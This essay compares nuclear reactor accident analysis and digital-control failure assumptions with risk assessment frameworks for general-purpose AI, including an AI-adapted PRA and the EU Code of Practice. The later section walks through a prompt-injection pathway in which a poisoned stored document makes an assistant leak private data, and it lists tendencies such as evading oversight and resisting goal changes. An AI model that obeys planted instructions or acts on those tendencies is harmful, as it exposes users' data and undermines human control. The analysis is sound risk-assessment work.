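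For very small reactors, the NRC has proposed something closer to the old maximum credible accident. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes a planned Part 57, which would be open to reactors that meet two conditions. The dose at the site boundary must stay within 1 rem in a maximum hypothetical or maximum credible accident, and the reactor may contain at most ten tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The fuel limit is useful because it restricts both the radioactivity available for release and the decay heat, whatever starts the accident.

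### Defining the design basis by frequency

Most of the NRC's 2026 licensing proposal concerns the older rules, Parts 50 and 52. These define safety-related equipment partly by its role in "design basis events" but give no general definition of those events. In practice, Chapter 15's list has served as the definition. The NRC now considers that list a poor fit for many new designs. The agency must also follow a May 2025 presidential order that calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" that focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".

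The proposed rule would add definitions of design basis and beyond-design-basis events. The numbers are in a draft guide, DG-1454, described in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

| Category | Frequency of the initiating event per reactor-year | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis event | 10⁻⁴ or more | Traditional pessimistic methods |
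| Beyond-design-basis event | From 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁴, or named in a regulation | Realistic assumptions, with checks on uncertainty, safety margins, defence in depth and cliff-edge effects |
| Non-credible event | Below 10⁻⁶, or excluded by qualitative criteria | None, unless a regulation requires it |

The frequencies are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence. If the best estimate for an event is once in 100,000 years but the upper limit is once in 10,000 years, it counts as a design basis event. Poor knowledge of an event's frequency therefore pushes it into a stricter category, which seems right.

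As with failed shutdown, operating experience alone cannot establish frequencies this low. Showing at 95 per cent confidence that an event's frequency is below 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 reactor-years without the event, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁶ would take three million. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 in total. Analysts have to rely on models and on failure records for individual parts, so the accuracy of a figure below 10⁻⁶ for a new design depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it.

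NEI 18-04 sorts whole sequences, while DG-1454 sorts only the events that start them. In the worked example, losing normal cooling is a design basis event under DG-1454 because it happens three times in 100 years. It would still be one if a shared cause could disable both the backup and the reserve. The NRC chose to sort only the starting events because estimating the frequency of a sequence usually takes a full risk assessment or something similar, which Part 50 does not require.

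That choice saves work, but it leaves combinations of failures to the single-failure criterion and to special rules such as those on station blackout and failed shutdown. It also makes the definition of an event important. Suppose something happens once in 5,000 years and has three equally likely causes. It belongs in the design basis if it is counted as one event, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, but not if each cause is counted as a separate event, at about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The draft guide includes directions on grouping events, and their quality may matter as much as the thresholds.

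#### What could drop out

The NRC acknowledges that the change could remove some events from consideration as non-credible if no regulation specifically covers them. A slide in its public meeting presentation, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), lists "no regulatory treatment" for these events. Station blackout and failed shutdown would still be considered because specific regulations cover them.

Under a related change, applicants would no longer have to evaluate rod ejection, one of the standard accidents in Chapter 15, or rod drop. They could instead propose a different design basis accident for the systems that control the chain reaction. This is reasonable for a reactor whose rods could not be ejected, but it gives applicants more say over which accidents are on the list.

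Applicants would still have to assume that a substantial amount of radioactivity escapes from the fuel, then calculate the dose outside the plant, counting only on safety-related features to reduce it. This calculation gives some protection against accidents that the list leaves out, because it depends little on how an accident begins.

#### The committee's objections

The ACRS called the approach "viable" in July 2026 and supported the proposal overall, but it had several reservations.

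It suggested adding limits on consequences in each category, as NEI 18-04 does, because risk depends on consequences as well as frequency. It also predicted confusion over terms, because NEI 18-04 and the proposed rule would both use "design basis event", with different meanings and cut-offs, and Part 50 would still not define "design basis accident".

The committee's most important objection was about defence in depth. The draft guide treats compliance with the older rules as proof that a plant has enough of it. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors but saw no obvious reason to accept it for others. The rules on blackout and failed shutdown came from experience with water-cooled plants and reflect their weaknesses. A salt-cooled reactor could comply with both and still have a serious weakness that no rule covers. The committee suggested assessing defence in depth separately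 for such designs, as applicants using NEI 18-04 already must.

The committee also found the guidance unclear on when an applicant could count the independent failure of a separate non-safety system as part of the initiating event. This could change an event's category, since each extra failure lowers the calculated frequency. In the worked example, counting the backup's failure as part of the initiating event would lower the frequency from 3 × 10⁻² to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Adding another failure with a probability of one in 100 would lower it to 3 × 10⁻⁶, well outside the design basis.

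A similar gap appeared in the draft guidance on choosing sites. Applicants would calculate the dose from an unmitigated accident and use it to decide how thoroughly to study earthquakes, floods and other hazards at the site. The guidance covers a loss of cooling, but the committee could not tell whether it also covers a surge in the chain reaction without a scram, which could be much worse than a loss of cooling in some very small reactors.

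#### Status of the proposal

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. In August it estimated that the final rule would appear in December 2026, which looked optimistic given the chairman's timetable for the commissioners' review. The thresholds were still in draft in early October.

If the rule takes effect, the new definitions will apply to Part 50 and Part 52 applications submitted at least 180 days later. Existing applicants and plant owners could choose to adopt them.

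## Control software and AI in nuclear plants: assuming failure without listing its causes

The NRC's guide to building accident lists includes software faults among the things that a failure modes and effects analysis can miss. This gap matters more as plants replace analogue controls with digital ones that run software. A digital protection system monitors the plant's sensors and, if it detects a problem, inserts the control rods or starts the emergency pumps. Nobody has found a way to list every way such a system could fail. American regulators license digital systems anyway, mainly by having applicants assume that the software fails and show that the plant can cope.

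### Why copies of a program fail together

Unlike pump bearings, which wear, and relays, which corrode, a program does not change with use. The NRC's *Research Information Letter 1002* (2014) explains that a digital system can fail when a combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers a mistake already in its logic. It quotes the Finnish regulator's remark that software modules "do not fail, they only display incorrect behavior".

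Engineers usually protect against wear with redundancy. A protection system often has four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics. Four relays seldom wear out in the same week, so a routine test will usually find the first bad one while the others still work. *NUREG/CR-6303*, a 1994 NRC method for analysing computer-based protection systems, states that designers of analogue systems could usually assume that any shared failure came from a slow process such as corrosion. Slow processes can still defeat a system, as happened when badly maintained breakers failed at Salem. But four copies of a program contain the same mistake from the day of installation, and because all four channels measure the same plant, they can all trigger it at the same moment.

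Suppose each of four channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail together on a demand is 0.001⁴, or 1 in 10¹². If 5 per cent of a channel's failures instead come from a cause that disables every channel, the probability is at least 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, which is 50 million times as high.

| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails on demand |
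|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four channels, all failures independent | 1 in 10¹² |
| Four channels, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| Five channels, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| Four channels, 5% of failures shared, plus an independent backup that fails once in 100 demands | 1 in 2 million |

As with the scram systems, another copy adds almost no reliability, but a mediocre backup of a different kind makes the system 100 times as reliable. Engineers use the term "diversity" for serving the same purpose with different equipment or methods. The 5 per cent figure for shared failures is only an illustration. For software mistakes alone, the shared fraction could be close to 100 per cent, which would make four channels hardly more reliable than one.

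Operating records do not provide a better figure. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) found 43 digital failures among 1,580 event reports that American plants filed with the NRC from 2016 to 2023. Twenty of the failures involved software. A larger industry database listed 178 software-related events from 1997 to 2023, but 61 per cent had no known cause. Neither source consistently recorded how often the equipment had to work, so nobody can turn the counts into failure rates.

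Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which classed 18 of 97 digital events as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. Plants have to report serious events but not minor ones, so the share among all failures could be much lower.

### An attempt to list the ways software fails

In 2008 the ACRS told the NRC's commissioners that the industry did not understand digital failure modes well, and the commissioners asked staff to report on progress. Staff interviewed experts, read more than 150 publications and compared eleven existing sets of failure modes. The most informative set they started with came from a French nuclear safety institute, IRSN. It had four entries:

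- The software performs its function too early, too late or not at all.
- It produces the wrong value.
- It does something unwanted.
- It interferes with another piece of software.

The ACRS had suggested its own list, with entries such as "crash" and "hang", and staff could fit all of them under the first three headings.

Lists like this can be short because they describe effects instead of causes. Whatever the mistake in the program, its output can only be late, missing, wrong or unwanted. But a reviewer can't judge from such general headings whether a particular system is safe. The fourth is especially difficult because two pieces of software can each meet their own specification while one disturbs the other, and ordinary testing may never reveal the interference.

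The staff merged the eleven sets into one but did not claim that it was complete. Several experts doubted that anyone could produce a complete set for even a moderately complex system. One of them, Michael Holloway, said "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". The NRC concluded that its merged list might be useful in design but might not be suitable for judging a system's safety, and decided to stop looking for more failure modes.

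Analysing software one fault at a time did not solve the problem either. NRC staff found six versions of that method but no sound technical basis for requiring any of them. One reason, according to a draft of the agency's *RIL-1101* (2014), is that engineering mistakes in complex digital systems tend to be pervasive, whereas a hardware failure typically occurs in one component, and fault trees and event trees are poorly suited to pervasive causes.

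Testing alone can rule out a shared software fault only in very simple devices, because the applicant must try every combination of inputs, every sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million combinations, which a machine running 1,000 tests a second could finish in under 20 minutes. At that rate, testing every sequence of two combinations would take about 35 years.

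### Assuming the failure

The AEC acknowledged this gap when it published its general design criteria in 1971, noting that they did not yet deal with "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems. Digital equipment made the problem more urgent because one programming error could defeat the redundant channels and, as the NRC warned in the 1990s, more than one layer of defence in depth. In a 1992 draft reproduced by the National Academies, NRC staff called software design errors "credible" common-mode failures, an older term for common-cause failures.

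The commissioners set the policy in July 1993, in response to a staff paper numbered SECY-93-087. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* has four points:

1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity to cope with shared failures of the digital system.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated shared failure together with each event in the plant's accident analysis.
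3. If the failure could disable a safety function, something different must be able to perform that function or another that compensates for it. There must be a documented reason to think that the same fault is unlikely to disable both.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, independent of the safety computers.

The commissioners classed these failures as beyond-design-basis events, so analysts could use realistic assumptions and the backup did not have to be safety-grade. This seems at odds with the NRC's 2026 proposal, under which an event moves into a stricter category if its frequency is poorly known. But the frequency matters less here, because the analyst has to assume that the failure happens.

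The NRC revised the policy in May 2023 and updated its instructions for reviewers a year later in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). Applicants may now use a risk assessment to show that a shared failure matters too little to need a diverse backup, or rely on other protective measures if they can justify them. Otherwise, they still need the backup.

The new option is reasonable for minor systems, but for important ones it brings back a problem the 1993 policy avoided, because a risk assessment needs a probability of software failure and operating records cannot yet provide one. The NRC also warns its reviewers that some risk models leave out software details and links between systems. An applicant could partly address these problems by assuming a deliberately high failure probability.

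According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), regulators elsewhere also want diversity to protect against shared failures, but they accept different ways of demonstrating that diversity.

### A small pipe break with failed software

If a coolant pipe develops a small break at a pressurised water reactor with a digital protection system, water escapes and pressure falls. The software should detect the drop, scram the reactor and start the high-pressure emergency pumps. The analyst assumes that the software neither scrams the reactor nor starts the pumps in any of the four channels, and does not have to say why.

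The analyst then looks for something else that can do both jobs. For the scram, one candidate is the separate shutdown equipment that some plants installed under the 1984 rule on failed shutdown. NRC reviewers will accept it only if the same fault cannot disable it, it is reliable enough after long periods on standby, and it responds to this particular accident. It may not meet the last condition, because a backup triggered by high pressure will not act when pressure is falling.

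Operators may be able to scram the reactor and start the pumps by hand. They need instruments that do not depend on the failed software and switches that connect to the equipment downstream of it. In an invented example, they take two minutes to scram the reactor and eight to start the pumps, and a realistic calculation shows the core staying covered for 20 minutes, so they have enough time. The applicant must also show that crews can do this reliably. If they cannot, as is likely in a large break, the plant needs another automatic system.

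The calculation can use normal operating conditions and count on any equipment that the software fault leaves working. The result must stay within these limits:

| Event that coincides with the software failure | Radiation dose outside the plant | Barriers that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At most 10% of the guideline | Reactor coolant system |
| Postulated accident | At most the guideline | Reactor coolant system and containment |

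In this example the coolant system is already broken, so the dose and the containment matter most.

The analyst must also consider partial failures. The software might start one of two sets of pumps while the control room display shows both running. The NRC points out that a partial failure can be worse than a complete one, because operators may take longer to discover and correct it. The indicator light at Three Mile Island similarly misled operators.

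The applicant repeats the exercise for each of the other events in the accident analysis. Nobody needs to know what the mistake in the program was. The protection system has a defined function, so the analyst knows what will be missing when it fails. The plant also has a known safe state, with the chain reaction stopped and the fuel under water, and an independent backup that can bring it to that state.

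The independence of the backup is the hardest of these to establish. The backup and the main system may share a power supply, a communications link or a maintenance tool. Two teams may also write different programs from the same mistaken requirement. The NRC has a method for scoring diversity, but it warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone. Completeness remains a problem, but a smaller one, because the analyst has to list only what the two systems have in common rather than every possible fault in a program.

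### When the software does something unwanted

A backup can take an action that the software failed to take, but it may not be able to undo one that the software should not have taken. If a fault opens a relief valve, a second system that can also open the valve does not help. The two systems may send conflicting commands, so designers have to decide which takes priority. That choice is difficult for equipment with more than one safe position, such as a valve that should be open in some accidents and shut in others.

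A control system can also act wrongly in many more ways than it can fail to act. If it controls ten valves, each either open or shut, one possible failure is to leave them all where they are. It could also move them into any of 1,023 other combinations, in many different orders. Linking more equipment to one digital platform increases the number further.

NRC reviewers ask about these spurious actions, and the consequences must meet the plant's accident limits. But the analysis treats a spurious action only as an initiating event, one that happens during normal operation and not during another accident. According to the NRC, instruments on the equipment that moved usually show such actions, so operators have a good chance of noticing them.

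This is the weakest part of the method. The NRC says that some spurious actions occur only when a particular set of signals is present, and that unusual plant conditions can trigger hidden faults. An accident produces unusual signals and conditions, so it seems a likely time for the software to do something unwanted. Analysing every combination of accident and unwanted action would be impractical, which is presumably why the NRC doesn't require it. Physical limits on what the software can move would help because they apply regardless of the software's commands.

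### AI components

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned Adelard, a safety consultancy, to study AI in nuclear plants. The resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is on the regulator's website but is advice, not the regulator's own position. It mainly covers systems that developers train on data before use and then leave unchanged. Adelard thinks that justifying a system that keeps learning in service would be infeasible in most cases.

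Trained systems lack a detailed specification partly because developers tend to use AI for tasks they cannot specify completely, such as recognising a person in a photograph. Adelard points out that if developers could write down the right answer for every input, they could probably build the system without AI. Without a detailed specification, analysts may be unable to say what counts as a failure, let alone list every failure.

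Testing is also less informative for an AI component. Its output can change abruptly between similar inputs, unlike the cladding temperature in most pipe breaks, so a successful test may reveal little about the next case. Correcting a mistake usually means changing the training data or the model, which can alter the component's behaviour on unrelated inputs.

Adelard concludes that confidence in the AI component itself will very rarely be high enough, and that the safety argument has to rest mainly on the system around it. It describes three possible arguments:

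- The plant can tolerate anything the AI does.
- Other equipment or people prevent the AI's failures from causing harm.
- The AI reduces larger risks than it creates, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which is the usual British test.

The first argument comes closest to a bounded failure envelope, and it also covers unwanted actions. For example, an AI controller might adjust a flow rate while a mechanical stop keeps the valve from opening too far. If every position up to the stop is safe, nobody needs to predict which one the AI will choose. If the AI controls several outputs, every combination of them has to be safe. A random number generator behind the same stop would be equally safe, so the owner still has to show that the AI is worth having.

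The second argument relies on monitors. Adelard describes three kinds. One checks whether the inputs are within the operational design domain, the conditions under which the AI is supposed to behave properly. This is easy for a temperature but difficult for a camera image, because "good lighting" has no simple definition. Another looks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI, but it usually depends on the same model it is checking, and Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability.

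The third kind checks the AI's outputs and keeps them within a region known to be safe. Conventional software can often do this, because checking that a value is below a limit is much easier than working out what the value should be. A narrow region is easier to justify as safe, but it stops the AI from doing some of the things that made it attractive.

Detecting a failure is useful only if something else can take over. Another system can insert the rods for a reactor trip, but a conventional replacement is unlikely to exist for a task that conventional software could not do. Adelard expects that control will usually have to pass to a person, who must recognise the problem and have time to reach a safe state. This is a much weaker backup if the owner installed the AI because the task was too fast or too complicated for people.

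Adelard therefore recommends starting with systems that supply information, give advice or exercise limited control. For now, it expects fully autonomous systems to be used only where every possible behaviour is safe, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on what developers should consider when building AI systems for nuclear use. The NRC's annual conference in March 2026 included a session on whether AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries".

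Bye (2026), a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, discusses that question in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. He describes a machine-learning controller that kept the liquid in a chemical tank at the right level, where a classic controller could not be used. He thinks such a device might be trusted in a nuclear plant if it had limited inputs and outputs, had been tested for its intended use, and was backed by separate safety systems in case it failed.

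Bye is more optimistic than Adelard about what testing can establish, perhaps because his example is so simple. They agree that the plant's safety should not depend mainly on the AI. Bye sees a possible role for AI in ordinary control, where conventional shutdown systems can catch its mistakes, but says the emergency shutdown system "does not seem ready" for AI. The nuclear industry is still wary of using conventional digital equipment in emergency shutdown systems. Bye adds that an AI system that is right 94 per cent of the time may be good enough for some purposes, but that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

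## Lists and risk models drawn up for general-purpose AI

An AI component in a nuclear plant can have a conventional shutdown system behind it, and engineers know what that system must do. A general-purpose model that answers questions for millions of people, or runs software tools on their behalf, usually has no equivalent backup. People who want to manage its risks have therefore gone back to listing them. A version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) rewritten for AI and a code of practice under European Union law both come close to a reactor's accident list. AI companies also write their own safety frameworks, in which they specify levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards.

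### Adapting the reactor method

In a reactor PRA, the analyst can divide the plant into pumps, valves and generators and look up how often each fails. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can divide a neural network in this way. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. An AI system can also fail in new ways, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not expect. Their method therefore starts from the characteristics of the whole system instead of its parts, and includes a spreadsheet workbook for assessors to fill in.

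The characteristics fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects, such as cybersecurity. Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act. Impact domains are what it could harm: individuals, society and the natural world. The published taxonomy divides these categories into ten groups and about 60 "aspects". It lists individual hazards under the aspects only as examples, so assessors have to add others from incident databases, catalogues of cyberattack techniques and discussions with experts.

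Assessors then take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm would become possible. They also look for harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something they do not want. Harm from competence is harder to search for because nothing has to malfunction, a difficulty that fault trees also have in reactor analysis.

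More thorough versions of the assessment also cover pairs of aspects. Sixty aspects make about 1,800 pairs, which a team could review given enough time, but more than 30,000 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend relying on known and imagined threats for these larger groups instead of checking every one. However, one of their own examples of a dangerous combination is a group of three: advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a computer system, which together could allow an attack that no two of them would.

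Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and say that listing every way AI could cause harm is impossible. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their taxonomy works rather like the guide words in a hazard and operability study. They acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples supplied and overlook unusual risks. NRC staff warned about the same problem when they told reactor designers to do their own search before consulting existing lists.

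Working backwards from the harm helps less for general-purpose AI than it did for Rasmussen's team, who could start from the melting of the fuel. The AI taxonomy has 18 impact domains, ranging from people's bodies to social cohesion and ecosystems, and they cover so much of what people might care about that starting from them rules out very little.

### Following one pathway to an estimate

After identifying a hazard, assessors trace a pathway from it to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example of a six-element pathway for a system that, like many business products, looks up stored documents before answering a question.

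| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Characteristic of the system | It can add outside documents to its own reference files |
| First hazard | An attacker supplies a document with misleading data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and stores it |
| How the problem spreads | A later question retrieves the document, and the system acts on it |
| Final hazard | The system sends private data to someone who should not have it |
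| Harm | People lose their privacy |

Assessors can build the chain forwards with an event tree or backwards with a fault tree. They then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply these probabilities. The estimates below are invented, except for the 30 per cent, which comes from a hypothetical test result that Wisakanto and colleagues use to show how to use evidence in a different pathway.

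| Step, over one year | Estimate | Plausible range | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets a poisoned document into the files | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Judgement, helped by reports of past attacks |
| A user's question retrieves it | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Judgement about how people will use the system |
| The system follows the hidden instructions | 0.3 | 0.3 | Test results |
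| Nothing blocks the outgoing data | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | Judgement, helped by tests of the security software |

The central estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.015, or about one in 67 per year. It falls to about one in 3,300 if every judged step is at the favourable end of its range, and rises to about one in nine if every one is at the unfavourable end. The judged steps account for all of this 360-fold spread.

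The workbook allows for this by using broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Of its nine likelihood bands, the highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 and the lowest covers events less likely than one in a trillion. In this example, the central estimate falls below the top band and the unfavourable estimate falls inside it. The bands show that the estimates are imprecise, but an assessor still has to choose a single band.

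The single measured number, a 30 per cent success rate, describes only particular documents under particular test conditions. If an attacker submits ten different documents, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. An attacker who finds one that works can also use it again on every company with the same product. The product's failure rate therefore depends partly on what attackers decide to do, whereas an engineer can treat a reactor valve's failure rate as a property of the valve, because a weak valve is not used more often for being weak.

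Severity is easier to estimate for this pathway. The company knows how many people's records the system can reach, and past data breaches give some idea of the cost. The workbook has six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with separate scales for harms such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Harms such as a loss of public trust have no comparable records, so assessors must rely mainly on structured expert judgement.

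A fixed table then converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. The summary likewise reports the highest level in each group of aspects, so that minor risks do not dilute serious ones.

This is cautious about individual pathways but can understate the total risk. Suppose a system has 50 independent routes to the same harm, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year. The chance that at least one occurs in a given year is nearly one in 20, but the summary would show the level for one in 1,000. A reactor analyst, by contrast, adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that melt the core. The AI workbook does produce a second table that counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

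Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may not be reproducible, that nobody can properly check them for events that have never happened, and that no version of the method can deal fully with risks nobody has imagined. They published the workbook as an early test version and planned to publish full case studies later. For now, its main benefit is probably that assessors must write down their assumptions. Someone who thinks "0.5" understates how active attackers are can see where that number enters the calculation and change it.

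Lewis's review group argued that an incomplete assessment can still rank risks. That argument is weaker for AI, because an AI assessment compares data breaches, which have records, with events that have hardly any, such as a loss of human control over a model.

### The European list

The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to lead the drafting. In a statement on the web page *AI Act Documents*, the chairs describe the Code as a voluntary tool. Following it helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof.

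The chapter concerns "systemic risks", which are specific to the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. Every company that signs must assess four of them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model enables an attack or accident, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or obtain.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
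- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must consider include major accidents and risks to privacy, mental health and animal welfare, as well as concentration of power. They must also consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. The Davis-Besse nuclear incident is the sort of near miss such a rule should cover.

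To help find systemic risks, Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, ten tendencies and 13 features of a model or its surroundings that could contribute to one. They state that the lists are not exhaustive. Tests must also include some open-ended exploration to find unexpected behaviour. This is sensible, because a company that tests only for the four named risks is unlikely to find others.

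For each risk, the company develops scenarios in which it might occur, then models the pathways that could lead to it and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The company must use "state-of-the-art" methods, but it can express the estimate as a number or a word such as "moderate". The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate".

This leaves far more to the company than Chapter 15 of the NRC's review plan leaves to a reactor designer. Chapter 15 names particular accidents, whereas the European Code names types of harm and the company writes the accident scenarios. Two companies could assess loss of control using entirely different scenarios, which would make it hard for a regulator to compare the results. But a fixed set of scenarios could go out of date quickly.

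CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the result as a loop in which the company assesses its risks and adds safeguards until every identified risk is acceptable. Like a reactor's accident list, the loop provides no assurance about risks that nobody identified.

The company must then explain in a report why it considers the risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the operating limits derived from a reactor analysis. But a reactor operator can measure the water temperature and keep it below the assumed maximum. The company behind a general-purpose model may have made assumptions about how customers will use it or which tools they will connect to it, and may have much less control over either.

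The company also reassesses its framework at least once a year, or sooner if an incident, near miss or change in the model suggests the framework is no longer adequate. An annual review may be too slow for models that change every few months, so the triggers for an earlier review matter more than the yearly deadline.

### Events, capabilities and harms

A reactor's accident list consists mostly of initiating events. The AI lists mix events with things of other kinds.

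| Entry | Source | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker supplies a poisoned document | Wisakanto and colleagues | Initiating event |
| An outsider or an employee steals the model | Samwald and colleagues | Initiating event |
| Skill at cyberattacks | Samwald and colleagues | Capability |
| Ability to evade human oversight | Samwald and colleagues | Capability |
| Tendency to resist changes to its goals | Samwald and colleagues | Tendency, closer to a hidden fault than to an event |
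| Access to critical infrastructure | Samwald and colleagues | Condition of use |
| Loss of control | Samwald and colleagues | Harmful end state |
| Enabling weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Samwald and colleagues | Harm, described partly through the capability that enables it |
| Failure of the power grid | Wisakanto and colleagues | Harm |

An analyst can start from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe. "Loss of control" is more like "the core melts", which is an outcome. It is worth listing, and an analyst can work backwards from it, but by itself it does not describe anything the system must withstand.

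The nearest equivalent of an AI capability in a reactor is the stock of radioactive material in the core, which affects how bad an accident could be but does not start one. For example, a model can be very good at finding weaknesses in software and be used for years to help companies repair them.

Some harmful pathways may have no initiating event recognisable as a disturbance. For example, a model might competently carry out an ordinary-looking request from a user who then uses the result to do serious harm. A turbine trip or a pressure drop triggers a reactor's protection system, but the corresponding signal for an AI system might be one request among millions that look almost the same.

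### What a capability threshold can show

Under the Code, a company must define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must mainly describe capabilities, though the company can add other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also says which safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached.

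The company uses a threshold of this kind to decide when to add protection. In the large-break calculation, by contrast, the analyst assumes that the accident has happened and checks that the plant withstands it. A model below every threshold could still leak private data when it reads a poisoned document, while the safeguards around a model well above a threshold could have stopped every attack tried against them.

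Thresholds could still limit the harm whatever starts the accident, as the proposed fuel limit for very small reactors would and a list of events cannot. If a model were truly unable to help with a certain kind of attack, no prompt or software fault could make it help. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to lower a likelihood because the system lacks a necessary capability, which is the AI equivalent of saying that an accident is physically impossible.

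A model's inability to do something is harder to measure than ten tonnes of uranium, which an inspector can weigh. A test establishes only that the model can do at least what it did in the test. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Wisakanto and colleagues think it is probably normal for tests to miss some of a model's abilities. The model may also gain abilities later, through further training or access to new tools.

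Samwald and colleagues respond by requiring companies to include a safety margin for anything that tests missed, improvements made after the assessment and safeguards that people get round. The margin serves a similar purpose to the extra decay heat in Appendix K, but the AEC specified that figure, whereas each AI company sets its own margin. The company also has much less basis for choosing a figure, because nobody has good data on how much of a model's ability a typical test misses.

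If testers try 300 times to get past a safeguard and always fail, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100 would succeed. If the public then makes a million similar attempts, that result is consistent with as many as 10,000 successes. The estimate also holds only if later attempts resemble the tested ones, and people who want to defeat a safeguard will look for attempts that differ from them.

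#### The nearest thing to a design basis

The Code comes closest to reactor practice in its rules on security. Each company must say which attackers its protections are meant to stop, and these must include outside groups not working for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

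This is a design value, like the height of a flood. A company can hire people of about that skill, give them a comparable budget and see whether they get in. The value may be too low, as the flood height was at Fukushima, because a hostile state could spend far more. Companies must also plan for other attackers they expect, so whether they plan for a state depends on what they consider likely. A company is exempt from these security rules if the parameters of a more capable model are already free to download, presumably because stealing the weaker model would gain an attacker little.

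The rules on misuse are less specific. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes attempts to bypass a model's restrictions with prompts or to retrain it. The company must also report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities. A test modelled on the large pipe break would also specify the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts, assume that one safeguard had already failed, and set a limit in advance on how much dangerous help the model could give. A company could write such a test and still comply with the Code.

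A company can reduce some of its duties, such as giving outside evaluators access after release, by arguing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. This is a rough counterpart to the bounding case. A reactor analyst can base this kind of argument on physics, but AI companies have no comparable rule for inferring that a model with slightly better scores will be slightly more dangerous, or that a model with the same scores will behave the same way.

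The reference model must be one the company knows well. To qualify, it must, among other things, either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The second route is weaker because a period without a known disaster is poor evidence about rare disasters, as it was for reactor scrams.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A signatory to the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify those criteria, send its framework to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if the model meets the criteria. Several companies had such frameworks before the Code existed, including Anthropic and OpenAI from 2023 and Google DeepMind from 2024.

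Wisakanto and colleagues criticise these frameworks, in the versions available by mid-2025, for using coarse categories and for focusing on misuse and particular capabilities while neglecting how capabilities combine. They also say that companies mostly test what a model can do now, which gives little warning of a sudden jump in capability, and that companies treat building a more capable model as the default instead of requiring a justification for it. They add that the thresholds lack numbers and that companies usually carry out the evaluations themselves.

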